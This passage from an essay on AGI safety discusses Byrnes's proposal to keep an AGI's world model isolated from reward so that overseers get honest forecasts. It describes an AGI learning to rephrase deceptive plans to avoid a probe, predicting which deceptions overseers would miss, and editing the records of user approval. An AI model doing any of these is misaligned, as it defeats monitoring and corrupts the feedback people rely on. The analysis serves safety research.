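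A reward-free world model doesn't prevent the policy from learning to avoid thoughts that set off the probe while still pursuing plans that deceive people. In Byrnes's picture, the penalty would lower the valence of those thoughts, and the AGI would learn to think about the same plans in other terms. Using the probe only for monitoring, with no effect on reward, would also remove this pressure, but engineers would then need another way to correct the behaviour that the probe detects.

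### What isolation offers an overseer

The most direct benefit is a forecast that doesn't become more optimistic just because the AGI wants a plan to work. If an AGI proposes to reorganise a hospital, its overseers need to know what would probably go wrong. Blocking reward gradients, outcome-based replay weights and task labels would remove several sources of optimism from that forecast. The selection of evidence would remain a source of optimism, as in the widget example.

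Companies handle that problem with a red team, a separate group whose job is to find flaws. Byrnes observes that the group does better partly because its members *want* the plan to fail. An AGI could include a second policy that earns reward for finding failures and feeds what it finds into the same world model. In the widget example, the second policy would look for the seven unfavourable considerations the first policy skipped. It would have its own bias, so the world model would also need the missing favourable considerations.

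Isolation might also make the world model easier to inspect, but Byrnes lists several reasons not to rely on inspection. Some learned knowledge, such as the habits of a charismatic salesperson, may be impossible to describe, and a model could contain millions of entries. The model would also keep changing, and a company that paused its AGI to study each change could lose to a less careful competitor.

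Automation could help with the large number of concepts to inspect. Suppose a world model has a million concepts, an automated inspector needs ten seconds for each, and a thousand inspectors work in parallel. They would finish in under three hours. If 1% of the concepts changed each day, checking only those would take less than two minutes, so the AGI would hardly need to pause. The harder question is whether ten seconds is enough to understand a concept, and isolating the world model from reward doesn't resolve it. Isolation would only remove one cause of change, so a larger share of the daily differences would reflect new evidence about the world.

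Overseers could also use the world model themselves. They could run a proposed plan through it and judge the predicted outcome by their own criteria, without consulting the AGI's value function. In Byrnes's view, a cortex without a steering subsystem would learn only what *is* the case and nothing about what *ought* to be. Such a predictor would have no goals of its own that could bias its predictions.

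But overseers who check plans in the AGI's own world model would share its mistakes. Suppose ten dangerous plans look safe in that model. A planner that searches for attractive plans may well find one of them, and the overseers will approve it. A second model that independently made each of those mistakes 5% of the time would expose nine or ten of the plans. Independence is hard to get if both models learn from the same log, so the second model should also learn from experience that the AGI didn't choose.

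### What isolation leaves unsolved

An agent can use an accurate world model to pursue a bad goal as well as a good one. If the kitchen robot were rewarded for an empty counter, an accurate model would predict that throwing the mugs away would earn points. A more capable AGI could use the same accuracy to predict which deceptions its overseers would miss. The best argument for keeping the model accurate is that distorting it gives no protection, because an AGI with good goals and false beliefs can also cause a disaster, and overseers need accurate forecasts to catch bad plans. But accuracy doesn't give the AGI the right goal, so Byrnes's revised series makes reward function design a research priority. Byrnes expects an AGI with the wrong reward function to be indifferent to whether people live or die.

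A related objection is that goals are mostly in the value function and the policy, which reward can still change when the world model is isolated from it. Goals in those components can be persistent and consistent. Brown and Young gave each coloured shape a single score and fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's choices. The scores predicted which shape the agent would favour in about 90% of the remaining pairings, although training had not required consistent choices between them. When two training goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could significantly change the agent's final preferences.

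Separating knowledge from goals makes bad goals easier to remove. Engineers could delete the value function and policy, keep the world model, and train replacements inside it, much as Nijjer restored a lost skill without changing the forecasts. A language model's knowledge and goals can't be separated this cleanly. The new value function would still need a better reward than the old one, and the engineers would have to notice the problem while they could still switch the AGI off.

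New concepts cause problems even if the original goals were good. Suppose an AGI values its users' approval and discovers after a year that it can edit the records of that approval. Its world model should include this fact, but its value head was never trained on such a state and may rate it very highly. Byrnes compares the problem to that of a newly elected president who wants to stay honest but has no reliable way to ensure it.

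The engineers could respond by having the value head give low ratings to states unlike any they have reviewed. The AGI would then leave the records alone until someone had examined the idea, but it would also ignore good new ideas in the meantime. A new concept may also look too much like an old one to get a low rating.

That delay is one source of commercial pressure against isolating the world model from reward. Reward-shaped models may perform better, and Byrnes expects that completely preventing desires from affecting beliefs would cripple an AGI's competence or slow its learning. A company that isolated its world model could lose to one that didn't.

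The pressure is stronger against some parts of the design than others. Stop-gradients have often reduced performance only slightly when prediction provided a strong training signal, and in the language-model experiments, a prediction stage made later training on task reward more successful. Companies might therefore keep stop-gradients and a prediction stage for their own benefit. Restricting what an AGI may read, investigate and think about would reduce its usefulness much more, because much of that usefulness comes from making those choices well. Regulators or customers would probably have to demand such restrictions, and they would need a way to check that a company had kept them.
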